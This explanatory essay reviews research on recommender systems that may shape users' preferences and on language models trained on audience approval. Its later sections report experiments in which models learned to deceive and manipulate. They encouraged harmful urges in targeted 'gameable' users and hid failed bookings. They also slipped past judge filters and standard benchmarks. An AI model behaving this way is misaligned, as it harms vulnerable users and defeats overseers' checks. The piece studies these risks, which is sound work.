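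Kasirzadeh and Evans add these hidden interests to a causal diagram, in which an arrow means that one thing can affect another. Two kinds of path then lead from a recommendation to a reward:

recommendation → recorded clicks → reward

recommendation → user's interests → later clicks → later reward

Designers want the recommender to earn clicks by picking good articles. It could also earn them by changing what users are interested in, so rewarding clicks may give it an incentive to do that. This second way of earning clicks is hard to remove, because the recommender needs a record of users' reactions to learn which recommendations succeed, and those reactions depend on users' interests.

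A recommender may not use the second path even when it exists, so the paper separates two claims. User tampering is "learnable" if the recommender can affect users' interests and doing so can raise its expected reward. A recommender "exploits" tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what it would have learned to recommend from the same training if recommendations had no effect on interests.

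Kasirzadeh and Evans built a simulation to test whether a recommender would exploit tampering. The recommender offers a user 30 political articles, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the other two kinds. Whenever partisan users see an article from the opposing side, their chance of clicking on articles from their own side rises, to a maximum of 75%. The recommender uses Q-learning, which estimates the long-term reward of each action in each situation.

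The recommender learned a strategy with three phases. With left-wing users, it spent most of the first quarter of the session trying out centrist and left-wing articles, which revealed what kind of user it had. In the second quarter it showed mostly right-wing articles, although these users seldom clicked on them. By then the users had become more left-wing, and it showed them mostly left-wing articles for the rest of the session. Right-wing users got the reverse. Centrist users, whom the simulation gave it no way to polarise, got articles that suited their existing tastes. The recommender went through the same phases with simulated users who had not appeared in its training.

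A rough calculation shows how this could increase total clicks. If the recommender shows a strong left user seven right-wing articles in place of left-wing ones, it loses about 7 × 0.3 = 2.1 clicks. If that is enough to raise the user's click rate to the 75% maximum, each of the last 15 articles then gets an extra 0.35 clicks on average, for a total gain of 5.25.

Kasirzadeh and Evans built the polarising effect into their simulated users, so the experiment can't be evidence that real people react this way. They took the idea from research finding that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation, but they describe their version as greatly simplified. The experiment does show that an ordinary learning method will find and use such an effect if one exists.

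It is less clear how much the strategy gained. A comparison policy that recommended at random for the first third of a session, then stuck with the most successful source, earned similar rewards. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because the recommender learned to tamper each time they retrained it, even though a less harmful policy would have done about as well. But the random phase would have shown partisan users some opposing articles, so part of the comparison policy's success may have come from accidentally polarising them. A policy that never showed partisans opposing articles would have been a better comparison.

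An operator could also tamper with users on purpose. In *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, a master's thesis inspired by an earlier version of this simulation, Sparr (2022) gave recommenders rewards designed to encourage them to influence users' political beliefs. An operator who did this would still be steering the system, but at the users' expense. Sparr says the thesis isn't meant to prove that such tampering is happening now, or even that current systems are capable of it.

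### Rankers that look only one step ahead

X's published ranker scores each post on the viewer's predicted reactions to that post. It doesn't plan a sequence of 30 posts, and its score doesn't account for what the viewer will like next month. It resembles the learner that compares 0.5 with 0.3 and serves the user's current taste, so it seems to have no incentive to influence the viewer.

*Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes what is probably the best objection to Russell's claim as a description of existing feeds. It accepts that a sufficiently sophisticated system would change people's preferences but doubts that today's systems do. Making someone more predictable is difficult, and the post suggests that any gain would be lost in random noise or dwarfed by the gain from showing people what they already like. It adds that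 telling someone about a channel they would enjoy gives them new information without changing their preferences. The post quotes a passage from *Human Compatible*, Russell's 2019 book, that goes further than the claim about clicks and lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* cites only a 2019 Wired article that Russell co-wrote as evidence.

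Some platforms have used methods that look further ahead. A reply to the forum post says Facebook experimented with deep reinforcement learning, which combines reinforcement learning with large neural networks, to adjust its notifications, but that it is unclear whether a short-sighted method would have worked as well. Notifications are also narrower in scope than the feed, so this is weak evidence that feed algorithms planned ahead.

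A ranker with no incentive to influence people can still do so. If it shows someone the political posts they already click on, their interest in politics may grow, and it will then show them more, even though it did not choose the posts for that effect. Whether the influence is accidental matters to an operator mainly because an accidental effect could go in any direction, while an incentive would keep pushing users towards whatever brings in more clicks.

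### How selection can bring the incentive back

A company usually looks at more than one click when it chooses which ranker to deploy. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* that this kind of choice can undo the protection of a short-sighted design. Auto-induced distributional shift occurs when an algorithm changes the data it will later receive, for example by changing its users' interests or driving some users away. An incentive to do this is "hidden" if it exists but the learner doesn't respond to it.

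In one of Krueger and colleagues' tests, a learner chooses in each round whether to "cooperate" or "defect". Cooperating loses it half a point now but gains it a whole point in the next round. A learner that cares only about the current round should always defect, just as a ranker that looks one round ahead should always serve the user's present taste. When trained in the ordinary way, these short-sighted learners almost always defected.

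They then trained many learners side by side and added an outer loop that, at regular intervals, replaced the lowest-scoring 20% with copies of the highest-scoring 20%. Each learner's own training still counted only reward from the current round. With large groups, however, the learners often ended up cooperating. Those that happened to cooperate had scored higher by the time the outer loop compared them, so it copied them.

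Even without an outer loop, a learner trained to ignore future rewards could still act as if it valued them. Krueger and colleagues trained learners by Q-learning with no weight on future rewards, and in three runs out of one set of five, the learners kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time. A learner that usually repeats its last choice has mostly cooperated in the round before it cooperates again. The earlier cooperation raises its score, but the learner attributes the gain to the current round's choice.

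Krueger and colleagues also simulated news recommenders that were scored on how accurately they predicted users' clicks. Showing a topic made users more interested in it, and users who disliked what they saw became less likely to return. With an outer loop, the recommenders became accurate sooner, but users' interests drifted faster and further, and the mix of users changed more quickly. At a given level of accuracy, the outer loop increased the drift only among recommenders that were right more than 60% of the time, and reduced it among less accurate ones. As in the tampering simulation, the researchers had built in the ways users could change, so they learned only how the outer loop affected the speed and size of the change.

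Their outer loop was a training method, but an A/B test, in which an operator tries two versions side by side, could have the same effect. Suppose both versions predict only the next click. Version A predicts correctly and shows each user what they already like. Version B has a fault that makes it overestimate how much new users like provocative posts, so it shows them those posts for the first three rounds. By the fourth round, its users have come to like the posts, so B's predictions are now correct.

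If the operator ends the test after three rounds, A wins by 1.5 clicks to 0.9 and the fault disappears. After ten rounds, B wins by 6.5 to 5 and the operator gives it to everyone. The operator has then picked the same strategy as the learner that looked ten rounds ahead, even though neither version looks ahead and neither engineer meant to change anybody. If the operator judged the versions on the latest round alone, B would win from the fourth round onwards, by 0.8 clicks to 0.5.

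This makes it hard to choose how long a test should run. Short trials can miss a delayed loss of engagement, as with Facebook's extra notifications. A longer trial would reveal the loss, but it also gives a version time to change its users in ways that improve its results. An operator that counts only clicks can't tell whether a good long-term result means people are more satisfied or just easier to get clicks from.

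Selection of this kind is common, and Facebook used it on its News Feed models. But it may be much weaker than the loop in the experiments, which repeatedly compared whole groups of learners. An A/B test may compare only two versions, and the operator can't select something like version B until it appears. Short trials would also tend to reject such a version. The experiments show that selection can restore a hidden influence incentive, but not how often it has done so in a real company.

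### Why obedience does not prove control

After three rounds of provocative posts, the user in the example wants more of them. A ranker that supplies them does what the user wants, and the user would probably say so in a survey. If control only means that a system does what people currently want, this user is in full control.

Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* that this idea of control is too weak. They argue that much AI safety work, which tries to make systems do what people intend, treats those intentions as though they came from outside the system. They instead describe a loop in which people's goals guide the AI and the AI's recommendations influence those goals. A system that satisfies intentions can then improve its results by making the intentions easier to satisfy. They report that in simple simulations, an AI could drastically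 change people's values even when its influence was a tenth or a hundredth as strong as the other influences on them.

Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, raises the same problem for his own proposal that machines should serve human preferences while remaining uncertain what those are. If someone's preferences change over time, it isn't clear whether a machine should serve the ones they had in 2022 or the ones they will have in 2035. A machine could also gradually change someone's preferences until they were easier to satisfy. He notes that culture and propaganda have long changed people's preferences on behalf of the powerful.

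Parents, friends and newspapers also shape what people want, so if any outside influence meant a loss of control, nobody would ever have had control. Mitelut and colleagues themselves say it is unclear how much control people have over their actions, given everything else that drives those actions. They also argue that AI systems should increasingly take over judging whether people's long-term agency is safe, which seems an odd remedy for the problem they describe.

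The objection still leaves a narrower conclusion, that obedience is poor evidence of control when a system could gain by shaping the orders it obeys. This affects the last of the three tests of steering, whether a change had its intended effect. Facebook's 2018 surveys could show that the feed had become worse because users still remembered or wanted something better. If the ranking had also changed their tastes, the same surveys might have shown no problem. The operator would still have all its controls, but it would be using a faulty measure to decide how to adjust them. Surveying the existing users again would not reveal the problem, but comparing them with people who had not used the new feed might.

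### What experiments on real feeds have found

To confirm that a feed works as Russell describes, researchers would have to show that it changes what people want, that this change increases engagement, and that the feed selects the posts that cause the change because of that increase. Recent experiments give some support to the first claim and very little to the last.

The clearest effect on opinions comes from an experiment on X in 2023. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks. People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one used X more and moved towards conservative positions on some questions, including the war in Ukraine and the criminal investigations into Donald Trump. Their party loyalties and their feelings towards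 the other side did not change detectably.

Switching users off the algorithmic feed had no comparable effect. The algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after leaving the feed. Gauthier and colleagues think this partly explains the result. Rolling back a ranking algorithm might therefore not undo the changes it has made to its audience.

This still doesn't show an influence incentive. The algorithmic feed increased engagement and changed opinions, but the experiment doesn't show that users engaged more because their opinions had changed. A feed that promotes lively conservative posts could cause the two effects separately. Users also follow new accounts partly because they have learned that the accounts exist, which the forum post would class as a change in information rather than preference.

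*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on X. For ten days during the 2024 US presidential campaign, the researchers changed how often 1,256 people saw posts expressing hostility to the other party or anti-democratic attitudes. Seeing more or fewer of these posts changed people's feelings towards the other party by just over 2 points on a 100-point scale. Reordering a feed can therefore be enough to change how people feel, but the researchers chose the order themselves, so the result doesn't show what a ranker would learn to do to get clicks.

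Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, showed nearly 9,000 people real videos on a site built to resemble YouTube and deliberately slanted some of the recommendations. Even heavy slanting had little effect on participants' views on policy. The exposure was short, so the study doesn't rule out a slow change over months or years. But it is evidence against the idea that a few rounds of provocative posts will usually transform somebody, as they did in the worked example.

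The PNAS study found that X showed people more of what they hated, but what a feed shows isn't a measure of whether tastes have changed. A more direct test would keep two groups on different rankers for several months and then give both the same feed. If one group still clicked more than the other on the posts its old ranker had favoured, its habits or tastes would have changed, and the operator could work out how much engagement the change produced. It could then check whether its A/B tests had been favouring the versions that caused the largest changes. Platforms already have the users and testing systems for this experiment, while outside researchers mostly rely on browser extensions, volunteers and a few weeks of data.

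## The view that competition takes away the freedom to change course

Even if an operator ran that experiment, learned that its feed was giving people a taste for quarrels, and knew which weight to cut, it might still leave the weight alone. If a calmer feed holds people's attention a little less well, some of them will spend their time on a rival's app and advertisers will follow them, so the operator can't afford to make the change.

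This explanation differs from Haugen's, though both cover much the same behaviour. Zuckerberg's condition that a fix must not noticeably lower engagement could mean that he cared too little about the harm, or that he expected rivals to gain any engagement Facebook gave up. The remedy depends on which is true. A more scrupulous chief executive would help in the first case, but would face the same losses in the second.

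### A game for two companies

A small game with invented numbers shows how much competition can explain. Two companies run rival feeds, and each can either chase engagement or reform. If both chase engagement, each earns 50. If one reforms alone, it earns 35 and its rival earns 60. The outcome if both reform is much less clear, so the table includes two possibilities.

| What a company earns | If its rival chases engagement | If its rival reforms |
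|---|---|---|
| By chasing engagement | 50 | 60 |
| By reforming, if joint reform pays | 35 | 52 |
| By reforming, if joint reform costs | 35 | 48 |

If joint reform earns each company 52, a company still does better by chasing engagement whatever its rival does. It earns 50 rather than 35 if the rival also chases, and 60 rather than 52 if the rival reforms. Both therefore chase and earn 50, although both could have had 52. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The companies would gain from a pact to reform, but they would need a way to enforce it. A company that broke the pact while its rival kept to it would earn an extra 8, so any penalty above 8 would remove the temptation.

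They might keep the pact even without a formal penalty if they expect to compete for years. A company that cheats for one round gains 8, but its rival then goes back to chasing engagement. The cheater earns 2 less in every later round than it would have under the pact, so four such rounds cancel the gain. The rival has to notice the cheating, though, and a company that secretly restored an old weight for three rounds would gain 24, which would take twelve rounds to cancel.

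Now suppose that joint reform earns each company only 48. Chasing engagement is again the better choice whatever the rival does, so the companies behave as before. But a pact to reform would now cost each of them 2, so neither would sign it. In this case competition isn't keeping them from something they both want, and the pressure to reform can come only from users or the law.

In both versions, a chief executive could truthfully say that reforming alone would cost the company 15, so that complaint is no evidence that the company would reform if its rivals did. The company's response to a proposed rule that would bind everyone is better evidence. The company should welcome the rule if joint reform pays 52 and oppose it if joint reform pays 48. This evidence is still imperfect, because a company may oppose a rule for its paperwork, or support one because smaller rivals couldn't comply.

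The size of a legal penalty matters too. A fine of more than 15 for chasing engagement would always make reform the better choice. With a fine of 13, a company whose rival had already reformed would reform too, since chasing would earn only 47. But if both were chasing, neither would move first, because chasing would still earn 37, against 35 for reforming alone. A moderate fine could therefore sustain reform without being enough to start it. Users could start it if enough of them preferred the better feed. If a lone reformer earned more than 50, companies would have no reason to wait for each other.

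To find out which version is real, researchers would have to observe all the large platforms in a market changing together. A trial inside one company can estimate the loss from reforming alone, but it leaves rivals' feeds unchanged. Researchers could learn much more from a law that applied to every feed in one country, if they could compare total revenue and use there with those in a similar country without the law. They would also need to know where people went, because a company has less reason to fear a rule that also binds its rivals if more of its loss from reforming alone would go to them. In the game, the lone reformer loses 15 and its rival gains 10, so a third of the loss leaves the market.

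### What a chronological feed cost Facebook and Instagram

During the 2020 US election, researchers had a rare chance to see what platforms lose by abandoning engagement ranking. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) assigned some consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a feed that showed the newest posts first, and compared them with users who kept the default algorithm. The study was part of a collaboration between Meta's researchers and independent academics that Garcia (2023) called remarkable in *Influence of Facebook algorithms on political polarization tested*.

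People with the chronological feed spent substantially less time on both platforms and were less active. Similarly, in a later experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues, the algorithmic feed increased use. A company that gave up its ranking while its competitors kept theirs would therefore probably lose engagement, as the game assumes.

The chronological feed was not clearly better. On Facebook, it showed people fewer uncivil posts and slurs, but on both platforms it showed more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. A feed sorted by time can't push dubious sources down the way a ranker can. The experiment thus measured what a platform loses by removing ranking altogether. Removing a single harmful weight from the ranker might lose the platform much less and do more good.

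The experiments with Meta also found little evidence that a chronological feed altered political attitudes, according to Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism*. Garcia took the results to show the limits of changing feeds to reduce polarisation. An executive could fairly cite them against a chronological feed, which had a clear drawback and no obvious political benefit.

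The participants in the Meta study had used the algorithmic feed before the study began, and Scimex notes that the researchers could not tell whether it had already shaped their views. The lasting effects that Gauthier and colleagues found among 4,965 X users make this a serious possibility. So although the Meta result is good evidence that switching off an algorithm does little to people's attitudes during one campaign, it only weakly supports the claim that the algorithm never affected them.

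The Meta experiment informs only one part of the game, which is what a company loses by reforming alone. The participants' friends mostly kept the old feed, so authors had little reason to write differently, and rival apps stayed the same. If the participants spent the time they saved on another app, a rival would have gained what Facebook lost. If they went to bed earlier, a rule binding every platform would not bring that time back to any of them. Time spent is also a different measure from revenue, and Facebook's revenue grew in 2018 even though time on the platform reportedly fell.

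Facebook's longer record is mixed. Demoting posts that were "bad for the world" reduced visits, but sending fewer notifications would have benefited the company within a year even if no rival had done the same. Facebook also needed no agreement with rivals to move away from engagement signals for political posts in 2021. Competition may well have made some of the larger changes too damaging to its business, but Facebook was clearly free to make others.

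### When institutions no longer need people

In the game, people can still push back as users and voters. In *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose much of that power without any machine seizing it. They call this gradual disempowerment.

The paper's argument starts from why economies, cultures and states serve people at all. People have some explicit means of control, such as voting and choosing what to buy. They also have an implicit protection, because institutions have always needed people to function. David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, describes this as bargaining power, since companies and bureaucracies have had to keep at least some people happy and healthy enough to run them. As AI takes over human work and judgement, that need shrinks and the explicit controls also weaken.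 AI also makes institutions better at pursuing their existing aims, including those that don't suit people.

Losses in one area then spread to others. Those with economic power influence culture and politics, and cultural change alters what people buy and how they vote. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people could lose their influence over society and be effectively unable to regain it.

Only part of this argument applies to feeds and chat assistants. A social media company needs people to run it, to write for it and to look at it. AI could replace much of the staff and many of the writers, who would then lose some of their leverage. Facebook overhauled its feed in 2018 partly because people were posting less, and a company with an endless supply of generated posts would have had less reason to worry. Viewers are much harder to replace, because advertisers pay to reach people who can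 buy things. The argument from dependence is therefore weaker for systems rewarded by human attention than for a factory or an army. Still, the company only has to keep people watching, which does little to protect their other interests.

The other steps go much further. If AI did most paid work, viewers without wages would have less to spend, so their attention would be worth less to advertisers. States that no longer needed their citizens' labour would have less reason to serve them. These steps depend on how capable AI becomes and who owns it, and the history of social media provides little evidence about either.

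*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chat assistants, examines a smaller, more immediate kind of disempowerment. It counts people as disempowered in a particular situation if, for instance, relying on an assistant distorts their picture of reality or leads them to make value judgements that are not authentically theirs. It does not treat deferring to an assistant as harmful in itself. The study describes Kulveit and colleagues' scenario as more permanent, structural and pervasive. It predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete directly with autonomous agents.

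Some writers think the cultural part has already happened. *Memetic Capture* (2026) claims that recommendation algorithms have proved able to radicalise political debate, shift elections and erode trust in institutions across whole societies, but it cites only one work, from 2014, in support. The experiments on real feeds do not support such a broad claim.

### Whether loyal AI advisers would be enough

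The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt raised the most discussed objection in the forum thread *Gradual Disempowerment*. He doubts that people would lose control in this way if each AI system reliably did what its designers intended at little extra cost. Commenters who share his doubts expect people to ask such systems what a policy will lead to, learn that they will lose power, and choose something else. Greenblatt worries more that a few people will use AI to seize power from everyone else.

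Duvenaud accepts that this may be right, but answers that loyal advisers don't necessarily solve collective problems, and that much depends on what it costs to coordinate. If that is expensive, he writes, "we might walk into a trap with eyes wide open". In the game, for example, a pact worth 2 to each company is worth 4 in all, so the companies would not bother with it if negotiating and checking it cost 5. Duvenaud is unsure whether such problems get easier or harder as everyone gets smarter together. He imagines neighbouring states in an arms race, each with a brilliant AI diplomat. The diplomats might settle the dispute, or they might race to make binding threats.

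If joint reform pays only 48, loyal advisers don't help, because an AI that faithfully served each company would advise it not to reform. One of the paper's authors argues in the same thread that companies and states develop and deploy most AI, and that people are in trouble if it serves those institutions' aims, because they are much less devoted to human interests than they seem. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) also argues that a system perfectly aligned at one level of organisation may still leave severe risks to society.

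The critics reply that the people who run institutions want to keep their power. Shareholders and directors would vote against any arrangement that took it away, and they could do so without a pact with anyone. On this account, AI might leave most people powerless, but not everyone. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a reader's critique of the paper, reaches a similar conclusion. It argues that even if wages vanished, the income would go to the owners of capital, who would be human. Its author guesses that scenarios in which everyone loses power even though AI is technically aligned are ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

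Jan Kulveit answers that formal owners may lose real control. The British tax authority still collects revenue in the King's name, but the King has little say in how the state spends it. Kulveit thinks the nominal head of a large organisation often serves it more than they control it. A commenter objects that English kings lost their power through rebellion, execution and the threat of more, rather than by gradual drift. The example therefore looks more like the violent takeover that the paper sets aside. Facebook is also a difficult case for Kulveit, because Zuckerberg's voting majority gave him real power to change the feed.

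The dispute over culture is the most relevant to attention-rewarded systems. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people with money will still decide what culture gets made, because they choose what to consume. It adds that people exploited by addictive products will visibly do badly, and that others will copy people who are flourishing. Kulveit replies that this argument treats consumers' preferences as fixed, when culture largely forms them, so whoever produces most of the culture also decides what consumers want.

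Kulveit's reply applies the influence incentive to a whole society. It is a good reason not to treat consumer choice as an independent check on a company whose product shapes the consumer. But the argument depends on the product shaping preferences strongly, and the experiment with slanted video recommendations found little sign of that in the short term. Another commenter doubts that volume alone would decide the outcome, and argues that if a small share of the world's AI is enough to make content about as engaging as content gets, a minority of producers could compete on equal terms, and people might prefer what suits them.

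The critique also gives what may be the most plausible version of the argument as it applies to chat assistants, though its author calls the whole piece rough. People often dislike hearing hard truths, and the market responds to that dislike rather than to their long-term interests. Companies that compete for these users could end up selling flattering assistants even if they knew how to make truthful ones, and could deceive themselves about what they were selling. The author found this more convincing than expected but still doubts the effect would go very far. An assistant has to be accurate wherever users can check it, that accuracy may carry over to other subjects, and a company's own staff have strong reasons to want the truth.

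Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the scenario described by Kulveit and colleagues leaves out conflict. He argues that it includes feedback that makes each loss worse but none that slows the process down, so society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. People have often organised against new technologies or redirected them, and he expects them to do so again. The 48 version of the game requires this pressure, but it won't always favour reform. Jedlička lists attachment among the forces at work, and users attached to GPT-4o fought to keep it when OpenAI tried to take it away.

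### The facts in dispute

Much of the disagreement between the three views is factual. One question is whether training a model on people's approval produces behaviour that nobody chose. Simulated competition for audiences offers a way to test this. If a model learns to deceive an audience even though its developers asked for honesty, good intentions are not enough. If it deceives only when told to, Haugen's emphasis on the people in charge looks more plausible.

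It also matters whether operators notice such behaviour and reverse it. If an operator never noticed, that would support the worry that the attention signal hides the damage. If it noticed and did nothing, it might have been indifferent or afraid of its rivals, and its private estimates of what a fix would cost could help show which. If it reversed the behaviour quickly at real commercial cost, that would count against both explanations, at least in that case.

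People may also be unable to supervise AI agents that act on their own. A participant in the *Gradual Disempowerment* thread argues that an organisation will not survive if its staff spend hours or weeks on decisions that AI could make in seconds. If so, competition will gradually weaken oversight even where everyone values it. But a few well-placed checks might catch most serious errors, in which case operators could keep those checks without falling far behind competitors.

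Finally, the views disagree about whether better signals or outside rules would restore control. If a company got a healthier feed just by replacing clicks with a better measure, while its owners and rivals stayed the same, that would show the signal had been much of the problem. If companies dropped the better measure whenever a rival gained on them but kept it once a rule applied to all of them, competition would be the more likely cause. If they opposed the rule even though their own figures showed it would cost them nothing, it would be hard to blame either the signal or competition.

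## What happens when language models are trained on audience approval

Two experiments have tested whether a language model learns to deceive or manipulate an audience when it is rewarded for that audience's approval. In both, researchers trained small models on the reactions of simulated people. The models mostly became more harmful or less honest, although nobody had asked them to, and in one experiment they had been instructed to stay truthful. Whether commercial chatbots would change in the same way depends on what real people reward, which other researchers have studied with human participants.

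### Training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied what could happen if companies trained chat assistants directly on users' ratings. Companies have good reasons to do so. Users rate answers for free, while developers have to pay the annotators who usually judge them, and users tend to stay with a product that pleases them.

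The experiment began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta with 8 billion parameters that had already had safety training. The model answered a batch of users played by a second language model, which rated the replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down, and ignored the rest. They then adjusted the model to make replies like those rated thumbs-up more likely and replies like those rated thumbs-down less likely. They repeated the process with the adjusted model and a new batch until the ratings stopped rising.

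Williams and colleagues ran this in four settings:

| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Support for a harmful urge, such as gambling or theft | To encourage the urge, sometimes with practical tips |
| Booking | Not hearing that the booking had failed | To claim success, change the subject or put the user off booking |
| Advice | Whatever led them to try something harmful, which they then enjoyed | To leave out the risks, so that more users tried it |
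| Politics | Agreement with their opinions | To agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

Before this training, the model behaved well in almost every setting, though it gave some harmful advice and tended to agree with users about politics. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. In one conversation, a pharmacist addicted to the lottery wondered about taking medication from work and selling it to pay for tickets. The trained model called the plan clever and advised her to watch the inventory closely so nobody would notice.

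The training method had no way to seek out manipulative replies. It could only reinforce replies the model happened to give, so small random differences between mostly acceptable replies must have been enough to start the change.

The model didn't need to plan ahead either. In therapy talk it gave one reply and got one rating, much like a ranker that counts only the next click. Such a ranker seems to have no incentive to influence users, but a chat model can get a better rating immediately by exploiting a weakness the user already has. Williams and colleagues call this feedback gaming and distinguish it from tampering, which changes the users themselves. A company that made its model short-sighted to prevent tampering would still have to deal with gaming.

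### How the model found the users who reward harm

In the first version of the experiment, every simulated user could be led to reward harmful replies. That is implausible for therapy, since many people seeking it would rather hear a difficult truth than be encouraged to gamble. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy setting with a mix of users, only some of whom were gameable, meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. The model saw background notes on each user, and the notes on gameable users described them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot.

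Even when only 2% of users could be manipulated into giving approval, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving everyone else suitable advice.

Some invented ratings show why training would favour this. Suppose that gameable users give an honest reply 4 and a harmful one 9, while everyone else gives an honest reply 8 and a harmful one 2. If 2% of users are gameable, the average ratings are as follows:

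| Policy | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 7.92 |
| Harmful with everyone | 2.14 |
| Harmful only with gameable users | 8.02 |

The targeted policy scores highest, but by only 0.1 points. An operator watching the average would see a slight improvement and have no reason to suspect that the model had begun encouraging a small group of people to harm themselves.

The notes about gullible users may seem to make it too obvious which users to target, so the researchers tried other cues. In one version, the only difference was that gameable users liked red and the rest liked blue. The model learned the harmful behaviour faster than it had with the notes about gullibility. In another version, both kinds of user opened with identical messages, and the model had to work out from the conversation which kind it was talking to. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable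 users and in 20% of conversations with the others.

Those mistakes are to be expected from a model that is unsure whom it is talking to. With the invented ratings, a harmful reply has the higher expected rating when the chance that a user is gameable is above 6/11, or about 55%. A model trained on those ratings would give harmful replies to anyone who seemed more likely than that to be gameable, including some people who were not.

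Williams and colleagues compare the result to a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes an otherwise normal model misbehave. An attacker usually has to plant a backdoor, but ordinary ratings created this one. The trigger was the kind of personal detail that an assistant with memory would store about its users.

### Why safety data, judges and standard tests fell short

Developers often mix safety examples into later training to preserve a model's safe behaviour. Williams and colleagues tried this with two public datasets, but it did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when safety examples made up 75% of the training data.

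The researchers had more success with filtering. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, screened the conversations before training and vetoed harmful ones. They tried asking it a plain question about harm, giving it a written set of principles, and having it score harm on a five-point scale. They also tried using vetoed conversations as thumbs-down examples. These filters often helped, but none was clearly the best, and the model being trained could still learn from borderline conversations that passed.

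The booking setting shows how a filter can make the remaining problem harder to detect. With the filter in place, the model stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and instead learned to discourage people from booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The judge often failed to classify this as deception, although its input included the failed booking and the researchers had instructed it to treat hiding errors from the user as deceptive. A user would eventually discover that a flight was missing, but might never find out why an assistant had discouraged them from booking.

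The booking result has a small weakness. The simulated error message also included an instruction not to suggest buying tickets after an error, which may have made the model more likely to use this tactic. But the model had the same instruction before training, so it alone can't explain the change.

Williams and colleagues then gave the trained models three standard tests. The first measures whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question when the user hints at an answer. The second measures whether it praises a poem or an argument more when the user claims to like it or to have written it. The third measures how toxic a model's text is when it finishes incomplete sentences. Training on user ratings often had no effect on these scores, and when only 2% of therapy users were gameable, the scores matched the original model's.

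The tests miss this harm partly because they cover different behaviour. A model can answer quiz questions correctly and still tell a gambler to keep going. The tests also report averages and include nobody like the gameable users the model had learned to target. Adding safety examples made the tests more misleading, because the therapy model then scored better on them while remaining about as harmful to those users.

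However, the harmful behaviour also appeared outside the kinds of conversations used in training, which makes the tests look less adequate. A model trained only in the advice setting consistently lied about bookings. A language model acting as judge could also recognise most of the harm in therapy and politics when it read conversations like those used in training. In practice, only the company that trained a model has such conversations, so an outside tester with public benchmarks would struggle to find the problem.

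When Williams and colleagues asked a therapy model to write out its thoughts before answering, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. Quite often it was also willing to deceive users for their supposed benefit. An operator who checked only whether this reasoning sounded well-meaning could easily have let the advice through. The reasoning may not reveal much about why the model acted as it did, because written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reaches its answer, and the researchers' prompt pressed the model hard to explain its motives.

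### How realistic the simulated users were

The experiment shows that if some users reward harmful replies, ordinary training can produce a model that identifies those users and caters to them. It resembles Kasirzadeh and Evans' simulation of user tampering in this respect. The experiment can't show how many real users would reward harm, because the researchers built that tendency into the simulated ones. They admit that some details are unrealistic, since the booking tool always failed and users who took up a harmful habit always had a good experience of it.

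The result doesn't seem peculiar to one model. Training also made Google's Gemma-2 models more harmful, including one with 27 billion parameters, although the researchers had spent less time tuning the settings for these models. Even the 27-billion-parameter model is small for a commercial chatbot. A larger model might be better at recognising both harm and vulnerable people, and the experiment doesn't show which would matter more.

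It is also unclear whether longer conversations lead to more harm. Williams and colleagues rewarded the model over as many as ten steps and found no significant increase in harm compared with one or two. They blame unstable training and expect manipulation to become more effective as methods improve, which is a reasonable guess that their results don't yet support.

### Training models to win an audience

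In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) changed the task from pleasing one user to beating a competitor. They trained two models with about 8 billion parameters each, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. The "bargain" of the title is giving up honesty or safety for success in competition.

For each product, the model wrote two pitches. Twenty simulated customers, all played by GPT-4o-mini, read both and chose one. The researchers trained the model on the majority's choice, along with the reasoning that had led to it, and threw the other pitch away. In a second method, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict what each customer had thought of the pitches. Training lowers this quantity:

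loss = −log P(winning pitch | product) − Σ log P(customer's thoughts | product, both pitches)

Here P is the probability the model gives to a piece of text, and the sum runs over the 20 customers. The plain method uses only the first term. Neither term depends on whether the winning pitch is true. The only protection against lying was an instruction to stay faithful to the product description, and the campaign and social media tasks had similar instructions.

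El and Zou then tested the models on 1,024 new products, candidates or news articles, using GPT-4o to flag harmful output. With text feedback, the share of flagged messages changed as follows:

| Flagged messages | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.27% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Campaigns: populist language | 26.69% | 29.87% | 23.02% | 24.97% |
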